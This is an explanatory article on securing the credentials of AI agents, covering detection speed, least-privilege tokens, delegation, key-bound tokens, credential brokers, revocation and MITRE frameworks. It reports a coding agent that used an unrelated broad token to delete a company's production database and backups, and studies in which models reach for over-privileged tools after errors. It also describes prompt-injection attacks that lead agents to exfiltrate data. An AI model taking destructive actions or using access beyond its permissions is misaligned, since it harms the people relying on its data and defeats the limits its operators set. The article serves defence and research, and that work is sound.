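An alert can prevent harm only if someone revokes the credential or cuts off access before the intruder finishes. Suppose log entries arrive within five minutes, the rules run every five minutes, an analyst opens the alert after 15 minutes, and revoking the credential takes another five. The response can then take half an hour.

Many intruders are faster. ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first point of access to another system, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Later CrowdStrike figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026), include an intrusion in which a group that deceives employees over the phone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The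 attacker in Sysdig's case gained administrator rights in under ten minutes.

Elastic's threat report measured an earlier stage, the time between infection and the attacker's login with stolen credentials. It averaged eight minutes across 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware on customers' computers. The stolen credentials were mostly passwords and browser sessions, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for agents' tokens. A detector that reads only access logs can't raise an alert during those eight minutes, because its first evidence is the login. Software on the infected computer might raise one sooner.

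To stop the fastest attacks, a program has to cut off access without waiting for a person. According to Cybersecurity360, Elastic concludes that a company must decide in advance which detections are reliable enough to trigger a cutoff. Use of a decoy key is a good candidate, but the detector in the example above that examined every access is not, because it would cut off legitimate work more than 100 times for each malicious access it stopped.

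### Reconstruction afterwards

Detection is much easier when an investigator already knows that someone stole a particular credential. Suppose the stolen credential made 500 accesses, of which 20 were the thief's. The same detector would flag 18 of those and probably at most one harmless access, for a precision of about 97%. Precision is higher here because malicious accesses make up 4% of the data instead of 0.001%.

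This partly explains why victims could describe intrusions in such detail after failing to notice them. Cloudflare could say to the second when the Drift attackers exported its support cases, but only after others had told it about the theft. Reconstructing an intrusion requires complete logs kept for long enough, but not fast alerts. It can show which secrets to replace and which customers to inform, though it can't get the stolen data back.

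### Elastic's rules and the Hugging Face intrusion

Elastic used published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion to match each stage to its existing detection rules. Some flag programs that collect secrets from environment variables. Others flag machine identities that read secrets or create new tokens, and refused requests from unfamiliar client software.

Elastic also lists signs that an agent was responsible, such as repeating actions that had already worked, or following a skilled step with a malformed command. It advises using these signs only as context. Legitimate agents also repeat themselves and make strange mistakes, so the signs are better evidence that an agent acted than that it did harm.

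Elastic's claim that its rules match the stages of the intrusion is retrospective, and Elastic sells those rules. It says it isn't claiming complete coverage. To demonstrate how its software groups alerts into an attack, Elastic replayed the intrusion using mock data based on public reports rather than Hugging Face's own logs. The replay therefore doesn't show when the first alert would have arrived or how many false alerts would have surrounded it.

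More alerts might not have changed the outcome, because nobody at Hugging Face connected the existing signals in time. The list is still useful to a company checking which kinds of activity it isn't watching. A convincing test would resemble the Dropbox exercise, with rules fixed beforehand, an attack the rule writers hadn't seen, and a count of every alert the same rules raised in the ordinary weeks before and after the attack.

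## Limiting what a credential permits

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran in the code editor Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential there didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed both the production data on the volume and its backups.

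PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make it obvious which to pick. Crane complains that nobody could limit a token to certain operations. Abdelwahab's list doesn't contradict him, since every level except OAuth grants for outside applications restricts only where a token works. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but a production token created for managing domains could probably still have deleted the production volume.

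Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. A week after the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to that interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

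The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the token system and the hosting interface have to enforce the limits. The incident supports his conclusion. The agent's written "confession" is much weaker evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to Crane's question.

Excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

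### Layers of restriction

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A company can apply it in several places:

| Restriction | For the bug-report agent | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The token can open code changes but not manage members | The token can manage domains and nothing else |
| Resource rule | The token works in one repository | The token works only in staging |
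| Separate identities for reading and writing | The agent investigates with an identity that cannot change anything | The agent looks into the mismatch with an identity that cannot delete |
| Policy for each task | The agent can open only the export of the customer who wrote the ticket | The staging job includes no deletions |
| Human approval | An engineer reviews each code change before release | A person confirms the deletion of a volume |

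These limits have to cover every credential the agent can reach. A narrow staging token would have helped little at PocketOS while the broad token was still on the disk. The Storm-2949 and Hugging Face intruders were also denied access with one credential but got further with another.

Surapani and colleagues add that a company should limit how much data a tool returns to the model. Many agent frameworks control only which tools the agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, all three let a developer choose the tools but don't check whether each call, with its actual arguments, is authorized. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any amount unless the payment service rejected the request.

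Coding agents are harder to restrict because they can do almost anything through a single tool that runs commands. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with such a command, so a rule that allowed or blocked tools by name would have had to block all commands or allow the deletion.

For irreversible actions, Crane wants a confirmation that the agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose a delay instead, which lets automated scripts keep working and gives a person time to notice a mistake. A delay is a good remedy for deletion, but it doesn't help when an agent has sent data to someone else.

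### What a scope cannot express

A scope such as "send mail" permits an operation without specifying the details of each use. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. The scope can allow the agent to make transfers, but it can't limit the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. Dividing the scope into smaller ones doesn't solve this, because the recipient and the amount come from the user's task and sometimes from data in another service.

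RFC 9396, an extension to OAuth, lets a request for access include such details. But *Beyond OAuth* objects that the agent then needs a new authorization for every call, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step. The paper proposes PAuth, which works out the permitted operations from the user's task and issues signed limits to match.

It is harder to write a rule that limits the purpose of an email than one that limits its recipient. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks that might use the same mail account. An agent asked to email Alice an update has to send mail. One asked to summarize unread messages doesn't, and an attacker could use a planted instruction to make it email out the mailbox's contents. The token is equally valid in both cases. A rule that permits mail only to Alice restricts the recipient, but it doesn't check whether the text belongs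 in an update to her.

### Policies checked outside the model

Progent puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy, which is a list of permitted tools and permitted values for their arguments. At this stage it has seen no text from outsiders.
2. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule permits.
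3. After a tool returns new information, the language model may propose a changed policy.
4. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, determines whether the new policy permits anything that the old one did not. If not, the change takes effect immediately. If it does, someone has to approve it.

A new policy takes effect without approval only if the current policy already permits every call that the new one would permit. A planted instruction may lead the language model to propose a policy that allows sending the inbox to a stranger, but the solver will classify that policy as an expansion, which requires approval.

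Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded. The first policy alone reduced this to 2.5%. Updating the policy reduced it to 1.0%, even though the researchers configured the system to approve every expansion. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions.

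On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues report little or no drop in the number of tasks completed, unlike the large drop with FIDES. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent complete fewer tasks because it couldn't restrict a tool's arguments. The researchers also permitted harmless read-only tools throughout the AgentDojo test, which probably helped the agent finish its work but would be riskier where reading exposes customer records.

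*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges the permissions that services already offer in a hierarchy, in which permission to manage a mailbox might include permission to read it. It then finds the smallest set that covers the tool calls a task needs by minimising a weight assigned to the permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the hierarchy doesn't always show which of two sets is smaller. Suppose the bug-report agent could find a customer's settings either in old tickets or in the customer database. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which kind of access is worse, and MiniScope's result depends on that decision.

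### Passing permissions to other agents

The bug-report agent might ask one helper agent to examine the customer's data and another to repair the code. If it gives both helpers its own token, each gets permissions that only the other needs. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that authority should narrow at each step of such a chain. It also argues that every action should be checked against the agent's identity and the delegated authority it currently has, including conditions such as working only inside the company's network.

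One way to limit a credential is to keep only the permissions that the user and every agent in the chain share. If the user's permissions are U and the two agents' are A₁ and A₂, the second agent may use only U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂. This prevents a support employee who can't see payment details from getting them through an agent that can.

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, lets an agent exchange its token at the authorization server for a narrower one for a helper. The new token can name the engineer as the person represented and the helper as the party acting for her. If the helper delegates again, the next token can also list the earlier agent, so an investigator can see who acted for whom. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only.

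Each exchange requires a request to the authorization server. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, describe how this works using HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a text to produce a signature from which nobody can practically recover the secret:

1. The issuer holds a secret k. For request 123 it computes s₀ = HMAC(k, "request 123") and gives the text and s₀ to the first agent.
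2. The first agent wants its helper to use only the projects service. It adds that restriction, computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "projects only"), and passes on the text and s₁ but not s₀.
3. The helper adds a restriction for the next agent and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only").
4. When the last agent uses the token, the issuer repeats the calculation from k and checks that the result matches s₂.

An agent that has only s₂ can always add another restriction, but it can't remove "read only" because it would need s₁ to produce a matching signature. The agent can delegate the token without contacting the issuer, but the service still has to ask the issuer to verify it. In Veski and colleagues' tests, narrowing a macaroon was 30 times faster than exchanging a token, and the whole process used up to three times less bandwidth.

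A macaroon prevents agents from adding permissions, but it doesn't keep the initial set small. CAPMAS chooses that set by comparing the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and selecting the closest matches. It found exactly the right set about 90% of the time and took 17 milliseconds with more than 3,100 operations to choose from. It removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have received if all the user's permissions had been passed on. If the set lacked a needed permission, no agent in the chain could add it, so the task would fail or someone would have to return to the issuer.

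### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even within its permissions, an agent may use more power than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. For instance, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error on the first try, and the agent had five turns.

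Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this as evidence that agents often choose excess privilege. Rates ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

Agents were much more likely to choose a broader tool after errors. GPT-5.2 began with one in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after a single tool failed in 13 and after two failed in 35. The PocketOS agent also turned to a broad token after a credential didn't work. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It reduced the rate slightly in one small model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and raised it in another, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically in least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to about 27%.

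The exact rates depend on the set-up. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found a rate of 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B instead of 55.9%. Yang and colleagues also discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools were more powerful, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest choices.

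The second study added a label to each tool that gave its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10. The researchers compared this with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. These were the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Broader tool before trying all ordinary ones | Broader tool at any point | Task completed | Completed without a broader tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
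| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the figure in the first column, the measure Yang and colleagues used, but mostly by making the model try the other ordinary tools first. The model often chose a broader tool afterwards, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. Labels and the instruction together had a much larger effect, but they lowered the task completion rate by 5.6 percentage points.

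Task completion fell further for other models. With labels alone, Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2% of tasks instead of 82.0%, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broader tool but completed only 19.9% of tasks without labels or the instruction, since it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. I'd prefer that behaviour near a production database, but a company whose agent stops at every temporary error may soon give it more permissions. Even in the best result in the table, the model used a broader tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so a company can't rely on the model's choice of tool where a mistake would be serious.

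### Tasks that nobody can scope in advance

The main objection to least privilege is that people use agents for work whose steps they don't know beforehand. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. Nobody knows whether the agent will need to read other messages or post to Slack until it opens the email. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe the same problem with coding agents. A common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and the agent can use them in every repository the user can open. Summarising the bug reports in one repository takes only two read-only tools, but the user may next ask the agent to repair the code, and then to work on another repository.

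One approach is to start the agent with few permissions and let it request more. This works badly if people approve every request, and one vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore propose "elastic least privilege". The owner sets a small permanent set of permissions and an outer limit. Within that limit, the agent can borrow permissions for a short time, which uses up part of a budget that refills. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use, and it can use less by returning permissions early.

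The price depends on the power of the permissions and on how close the session is to combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

W / (1 − φ)

W is the total weight of the borrowed permissions, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. φ is the share of the three dangerous elements that the session has had. Suppose an agent has read public bug reports. These are untrusted text, so φ is 1/3, and borrowing read access to the public code uses 1 / (2/3), or 1.5, units a minute. Adding write access raises W to 4 and gives the agent a way to publish, which raises φ to 2/3. The rate is then 4 / (1/3), or 12 units a minute. The system refuses any request that would give the session all three elements, however many units the agent has.

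The researchers illustrate this with a simulated attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the system blocks it from publishing anything. The researchers chose the numbers for illustration and haven't built the system, so the example doesn't show that the system would work in practice. They also say the budget limits exposure, not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. Their rule would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

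The other approach is to derive the limits from the user's task, as Progent, PAuth and CAPMAS do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar system for coding agents, CapScope, which predicts the access a task needs before the agent reads any text from the repository. The prediction limits the access of the agent and all its helpers, and instructions planted in the code can't influence it because the agent reads them only afterward. The prediction may still be wrong. Surapani and colleagues warn that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may yield broader limits than the user intended. They want researchers to report how often such systems block legitimate actions and how much work the systems create for users, as well as how many attacks they stop.

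*SkillScope* (2026) applies task limits to skills, the packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or nearly 10%, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. In tests, its restrictions cut such actions by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete their legitimate tasks.

The objection is weak for an agent like the one that handles bug reports, because its jobs are similar and a company can learn from the logs which permissions they need. It is much stronger for a general assistant, where requests for more access seem unavoidable. The outcome then depends on whether the person or program that approves those requests can tell a real need from a planted one.

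### Misuse of permissions the task needs

Even with perfect limits, the agent could do harm with the permissions its task requires. A rule that restricts the agent to one customer's export would have stopped the theft through ticket 790. It wouldn't stop a planted instruction from making the agent send that customer a false answer or add a security flaw to the code it is supposed to repair. The agent needs permission to write replies and code, so the token, the recipient and the repository would all be correct.

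Policies on tool calls also miss attacks that affect only what the agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among Progent's limitations. If hostile text leads the agent to tell an engineer that a dangerous change is safe, no tool call breaks the policy, and the engineer may approve the change.

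## Limiting how long and for whom a credential works

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with an agent's credential. A company can also shorten how long the credential works, or make it work only for the agent or only at one service.

### The window of misuse

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or until the company notices the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first:

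W = min(L, D + R)

W is how long a thief can misuse the credential. L is the time left before the credential expires when the thief copies it, D is the time from the copying until someone detects the theft, and R is the time from detection until revocation takes effect.

If a thief copies a one-hour access token at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average. If detection and revocation together take half an hour, as in the earlier example, revocation sometimes comes before expiry, so the thief can use the token for only 22.5 minutes on average. An API key without an expiry date works until someone detects the theft and revokes the key. The table compares that half-hour response with one of 12 days, which is how long the Drift attackers used their Salesforce tokens.

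| Stolen credential | Window if the response takes 30 minutes | Window if it takes 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token | 22.5 minutes on average | 30 minutes on average |
| API key without expiry | 30 minutes | 12 days |
| Refresh token with 60 days left | 30 minutes | 12 days |

A short credential lifetime helps most when the company is slow to notice a theft. But a thief who has the refresh token loses little when an access token expires, because they can use the refresh token to get another.

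Even an hour is long compared with the five-minute vault theft described earlier. A one-hour token copied at a random moment has at least five minutes left in 11 cases out of 12. A ten-minute token would have that long left in only half of cases, but the agent would have to fetch new tokens six times as often. Expiry would hardly have mattered in that theft, because the intruding agent had a client secret and could keep requesting tokens.

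Revocation can also take effect later than the company expects. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves, without contacting the issuer. An access token may then keep working until it expires, even after the company has revoked the refresh token behind it. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) explain in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a proposal from Accenture Labs, that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens this way. A service can ask the issuer about each token instead, which makes every call slower. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases.

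Rotating refresh tokens can reveal that one was stolen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of applications that cannot store a secret securely, so each refresh returns a new token and invalidates the old one. If a thief refreshes first, the agent's next attempt uses an old token, which the server can treat as a sign that two parties hold it. An Oracle access management product detects such reuse and revokes all the refresh tokens it has issued. But if the agent doesn't refresh for a week, the theft may go unnoticed for that week.

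### Tokens that need a key

A server can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token is useless alone. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out one method in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard:

1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys. It signs its token request with the private key and includes the public key.
2. The authorization server issues an access token tied to that public key.
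3. For every call, the program signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, and that the other details match the request. It refuses the call if any check fails.

A thief who finds the token in a log cannot complete step 3. Copying an old proof as well helps little, because the service accepts each proof only for a short time and only for one type of request to one address. The proof doesn't cover the content of the request, so the program still has to send the request over an encrypted connection.

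The protection depends on where the private key is. If the program keeps it in the same file as the token, a thief who copies that file gets both. Many devices have protected storage that can sign with a key without releasing it.

Mutual TLS does a similar job with certificates. When the agent and the service open an encrypted connection, each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server can tie the agent's token to its certificate. The main difficulty is that proxies and load balancers often end the agent's connection and open a new one to the service, which then no longer receives the agent's certificate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI and other companies, describes this problem. A signed proof inside the request can pass through proxies and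 load balancers.

If Salesforce had required such proofs from Drift, the stolen tokens alone would not have opened customers' accounts. But the attackers were inside Drift's cloud environment, so they might have been able to copy the signing keys or use them there.

### Tokens for one service

An audience restriction names the service that may accept a token. It prevents a malicious or compromised service from using the tokens it receives to enter other services, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the named service.

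Fett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that audience restrictions had proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and they considered tying tokens to a key more robust. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require audience restrictions anyway. The agent's application must name the tool server even if the authorization server doesn't support this, in which case the authorization server may issue a token without the restriction.

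The protocol's ban on passing tokens along also protects rate limits, request checks and monitoring that depend on the token's audience. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that a tool server can bypass these controls by forwarding unchecked tokens.

Suppose the bug-report agent reaches the code repository through a tool server. The agent sends token A, which works only at the tool server. The tool server checks A, then calls the repository with token B, which the repository's own authorization server issued. Someone who steals A from the tool server's logs cannot use it at the repository directly. The thief can still send A to the tool server, which may then use B on the thief's behalf, but the tool server's limits and logging then apply, which a direct call to the repository would bypass.

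Most of the protocol's other limits on stolen tokens are weaker. Applications send the access token as a bearer token, and the protocol only recommends that it be short-lived. The protocol does forbid putting the token in a web address, where ordinary logs would record it.

A tool server may consist of several small programs that pass a request from one to the next. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the server first exchange the access token for a transaction token. This short-lived token is valid for one transaction with fixed details, such as the amount of a payment. A thief who finds it in a crash report can't use it to pay a larger sum or make an unrelated call.

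### Credentials issued at run time

Workload identity removes the stored secret that a program would otherwise need at startup. The platform establishes which program is running and gives it a credential, as happens with the cloud roles described earlier. Kasselman and colleagues want agents to use the same approach, for which a widely used standard called SPIFFE already exists:

1. When the agent's program starts, a component of the platform gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it is on.
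2. An issuer verifies the evidence and matches the program to the agent's identifier.
3. The issuer gives the program a short-lived certificate or token, along with a new key.
4. The program obtains a replacement automatically before the credential expires.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they are difficult to replace.

Some services don't accept these credentials. The program can sometimes exchange its credential for one that a service accepts, but a help desk that supports only API keys will still require an API key. The evidence in step 1 can show that the company's agent is running on the company's server, but not that the agent is free of planted instructions.

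### A call through a credential broker

A broker can store the help desk's API key where the agent can't read it. Kenney and colleagues describe this design in Corvic Security Vault, their company's product. A call works as follows:

1. An administrator creates a "connector" for the help desk. It holds the service's address, the secret and instructions for attaching the secret to a request.
2. The agent receives the connector's identifier but not the secret.
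3. To read a ticket, the agent selects the connector and specifies the request.
4. The vault's request layer adds the secret if the request is going to the connector's configured address.
5. The help desk checks the secret as usual, and the agent receives the ticket.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers tested this by running code in the product's sandbox for agents. They made 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. One experiment used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service.

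All 16 checks gave the expected security result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had supplied no credential, which showed that the sandbox had network access. Without network access, it would have passed many of the other checks anyway. The researchers found no secret in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials. Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no authorization header. OpenAI's interface reported that credentials were missing, even while the GitHub connector was available. Attempts to get a token for the cloud machine's own identity timed out.

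The call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED reads it from the web address. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't lower the total of 16. But it means an administrator has to set up each service correctly. A service like FRED is also awkward for a broker because a key in a web address can end up in logs outside the vault.

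The company was testing its own product and ran only sixteen checks on two connectors. The researchers did not try redirecting a request to another address, capturing a token during an OAuth refresh or compromising the service at the configured address. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets, separates customers or records access. These questions matter because a broker stores many secrets in one place, as Drift did.

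The test did not include a misled agent. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault. In their own risk scores, the threat from replaying a long-lived token falls from 20 to 8, but the threat from a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a token doesn't narrow its permissions.

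Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar component, a credential wallet that runs as a separate process and signs for the agent. They recommend that it give the same message for every refusal, so an attacker can't work out its rules by trying different requests.

### When the thief controls the agent's machine

These protections work much better against a copied token than against an intruder on the machine where the agent runs:

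| Protection | Thief has only a copied token | Thief controls the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | It works until it expires | The thief can obtain new tokens as the agent does |
| Key or certificate | It is useless without the private key | The thief can sign requests with the key |
| One named service | It works only at that service | The thief can obtain tokens for each service the agent uses |
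| Workload identity | It works briefly, or not at all if it needs a key | The thief can request credentials as the agent |
| Credential broker | The agent has no service token to copy | The thief can request any call the broker allows the agent |

Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence within DPoP against malicious code that runs inside a legitimate application and uses the application's key there. An agent that follows a planted instruction poses much the same problem, because it has the right key and makes its calls from the right machine.

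The protections can still make it easier to remove an intruder. If the private key cannot leave the machine and the broker runs somewhere else, the thief has to keep control of the machine, and the company can end the misuse by disconnecting it. By contrast, after its key was stolen, METR had to replace every credential on the researcher's server because the attacker could have copied any of them.

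Malicious code can get around DPoP by signing proofs dated in the future and sending them to the thief along with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. Even without that requirement, the prepared proofs work only with the access token the code had when it signed them, so they become useless when that token expires.

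### Revoking a stolen credential

Suppose someone finds the bug-report agent's help desk key in a public repository. The company should work through these steps:

1. Find every copy of the key, every program that depends on it, and any other credential a thief could have obtained with it. For an OAuth grant, this includes the access tokens issued under it. For a stolen signing key, it includes every token made with that key.
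2. Revoke the key at the help desk, along with the credentials obtained through it. Deleting the key from the repository leaves it working for anyone who has a copy.
3. Close the leak, then give each program a new key, preferably with fewer permissions. If the company replaces the key first, the new one may leak in the same way.
4. Check the logs for later use. A refused request with the old key may come from a forgotten program or from the thief. A successful one means that the revocation didn't work everywhere.

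The log check also has to cover the time before revocation, when an intruder may have created new credentials, as the FBI warned in the ConnectWise case. If the company finds one, it has to repeat the steps for that credential.

Revocation is harder when several services rely on a decision made elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to notices of security events, such as a session ending or a possible token replay. A service that receives a notice should discard its saved tokens and check permissions again.

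The steps can conflict during an active theft. Finding every copy may take days, and that time counts towards R in the formula. If the thief is already reading customer records, it is usually better to revoke the key at once and accept that some programs will stop. In a planned replacement, the company can avoid an outage by introducing the new key before it revokes the old one, but during a theft that overlap gives the thief more time.

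### Why replacement takes so long

Procedure can also delay replacing a credential, as can the fear of an outage mentioned earlier. The article by GitGuardian's staff in Help Net Security criticises processes in which a replacement must go through a request queue and then wait for a weekly period when staff may change production systems. If staff discovered a leak at a random moment, they would wait an average of three and a half days for that period, about 1,000 times as long as the five-minute theft.

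Developers sometimes also leak a production key outside the company's repositories by publishing it through a personal account. GitGuardian says it has sent nearly 12 million warning emails to about 6 million developers who exposed secrets this way. A developer who gets the email may be unable to revoke the key, so the warning still has to reach the team that runs the system.

GitGuardian's staff recommend automating both revocation and replacement. This advice suits their company's business, but a manual process probably couldn't keep up with the fastest intrusions. But automation needs a list of the applications that depend on each key, and an incomplete list could lead to the outage staff feared. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend recording each connector's owner, permissions, expiry date and method of replacement, and practising revocation before an incident.

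Credentials issued at run time avoid much of this work because programs already replace them automatically. A broker could also help, since an administrator would have to change a key in only one place. Kenney and colleagues have not yet measured how long a replacement takes in their vault.

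## What security frameworks require

A company can check its credential controls against several published documents, which serve different purposes. MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS are catalogues of what attackers do, with suggested defences. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of serious risks. NIST publishes a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must apply and others may adopt. The EU AI Act is law, but its logging requirements apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

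### Stolen tokens in ATT&CK

Companies use MITRE's ATT&CK framework voluntarily. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, contains 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for attacks on companies' systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

One entry covers the theft of application tokens and another covers their use. In the second, last changed on 3 November, MITRE warns that someone with an AWS user's stolen credentials may be able to open a new session with the same permissions. That session may keep working after the company deactivates the original credentials.

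MITRE advises administrators to check that every cloud account is necessary and, where possible, to stop accounts from requesting tokens on behalf of other accounts. They should also keep a list of approved outside applications and block the rest, because general guidance to staff isn't enough. At Vercel, such a list could have stopped an employee from connecting Context.ai to a work account. MITRE also suggests tying tokens to a key and accepting them only from expected networks.

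MITRE recommends keeping service-account tokens out of containers that don't need them. Neither entry gives a procedure for revoking a stolen token. The closest advice is to investigate and remove suspicious applications, which would not necessarily end a session the thief had already opened.

MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2025) lists log sources and patterns to look for. One pattern is a token used at Google Workspace or Salesforce without an interactive login, often with unusual scopes. Agents normally work without interactive logins, so checking only for a missing login would flag Drift's legitimate traffic as well as the thieves'. Checking for unusual scopes may not help either, because a stolen token has the same scopes it had before the theft.

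Another pattern, which fits agents better, looks for requests that use a container's service-account token but don't come from the program the token belongs to. To detect the theft itself, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1528* (2025) recommends the Kubernetes audit log, which records requests to the system that manages the cluster. A program that reads a token file inside its own container makes no such request, so the log would probably show only what the thief did with the token afterwards.

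MITRE lets each company set its own thresholds, such as the maximum distance between where a token is issued and where it is used. The detection entries also don't set a retention period for the logs.

### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

ATLAS is a similar voluntary catalogue for attacks on AI systems. MITRE added lateral movement to it in October 2025. In release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) says agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

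One technique is to use an agent's tools to search document stores, code repositories, email or Slack for credentials. This covers the invented case of an agent that can read a cloud key pasted into a support ticket. MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* covers the related case of credentials in internal documents that a company has indexed for a model to search. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, includes the entry but doesn't yet link it to any defence.

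ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident involving AI. ATLAS grades the use of stolen application tokens only as "demonstrated", but ATT&CK links the same technique to 11 real attack groups, campaigns and programs.

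The two can be consistent, because ATLAS counts only incidents that involve AI-enabled systems. The grade of "demonstrated" still seems low after the theft of tokens from Drift, which is itself a chat agent. MITRE may not count that case because the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce. Either way, the grade doesn't mean that attackers have yet to try the technique.

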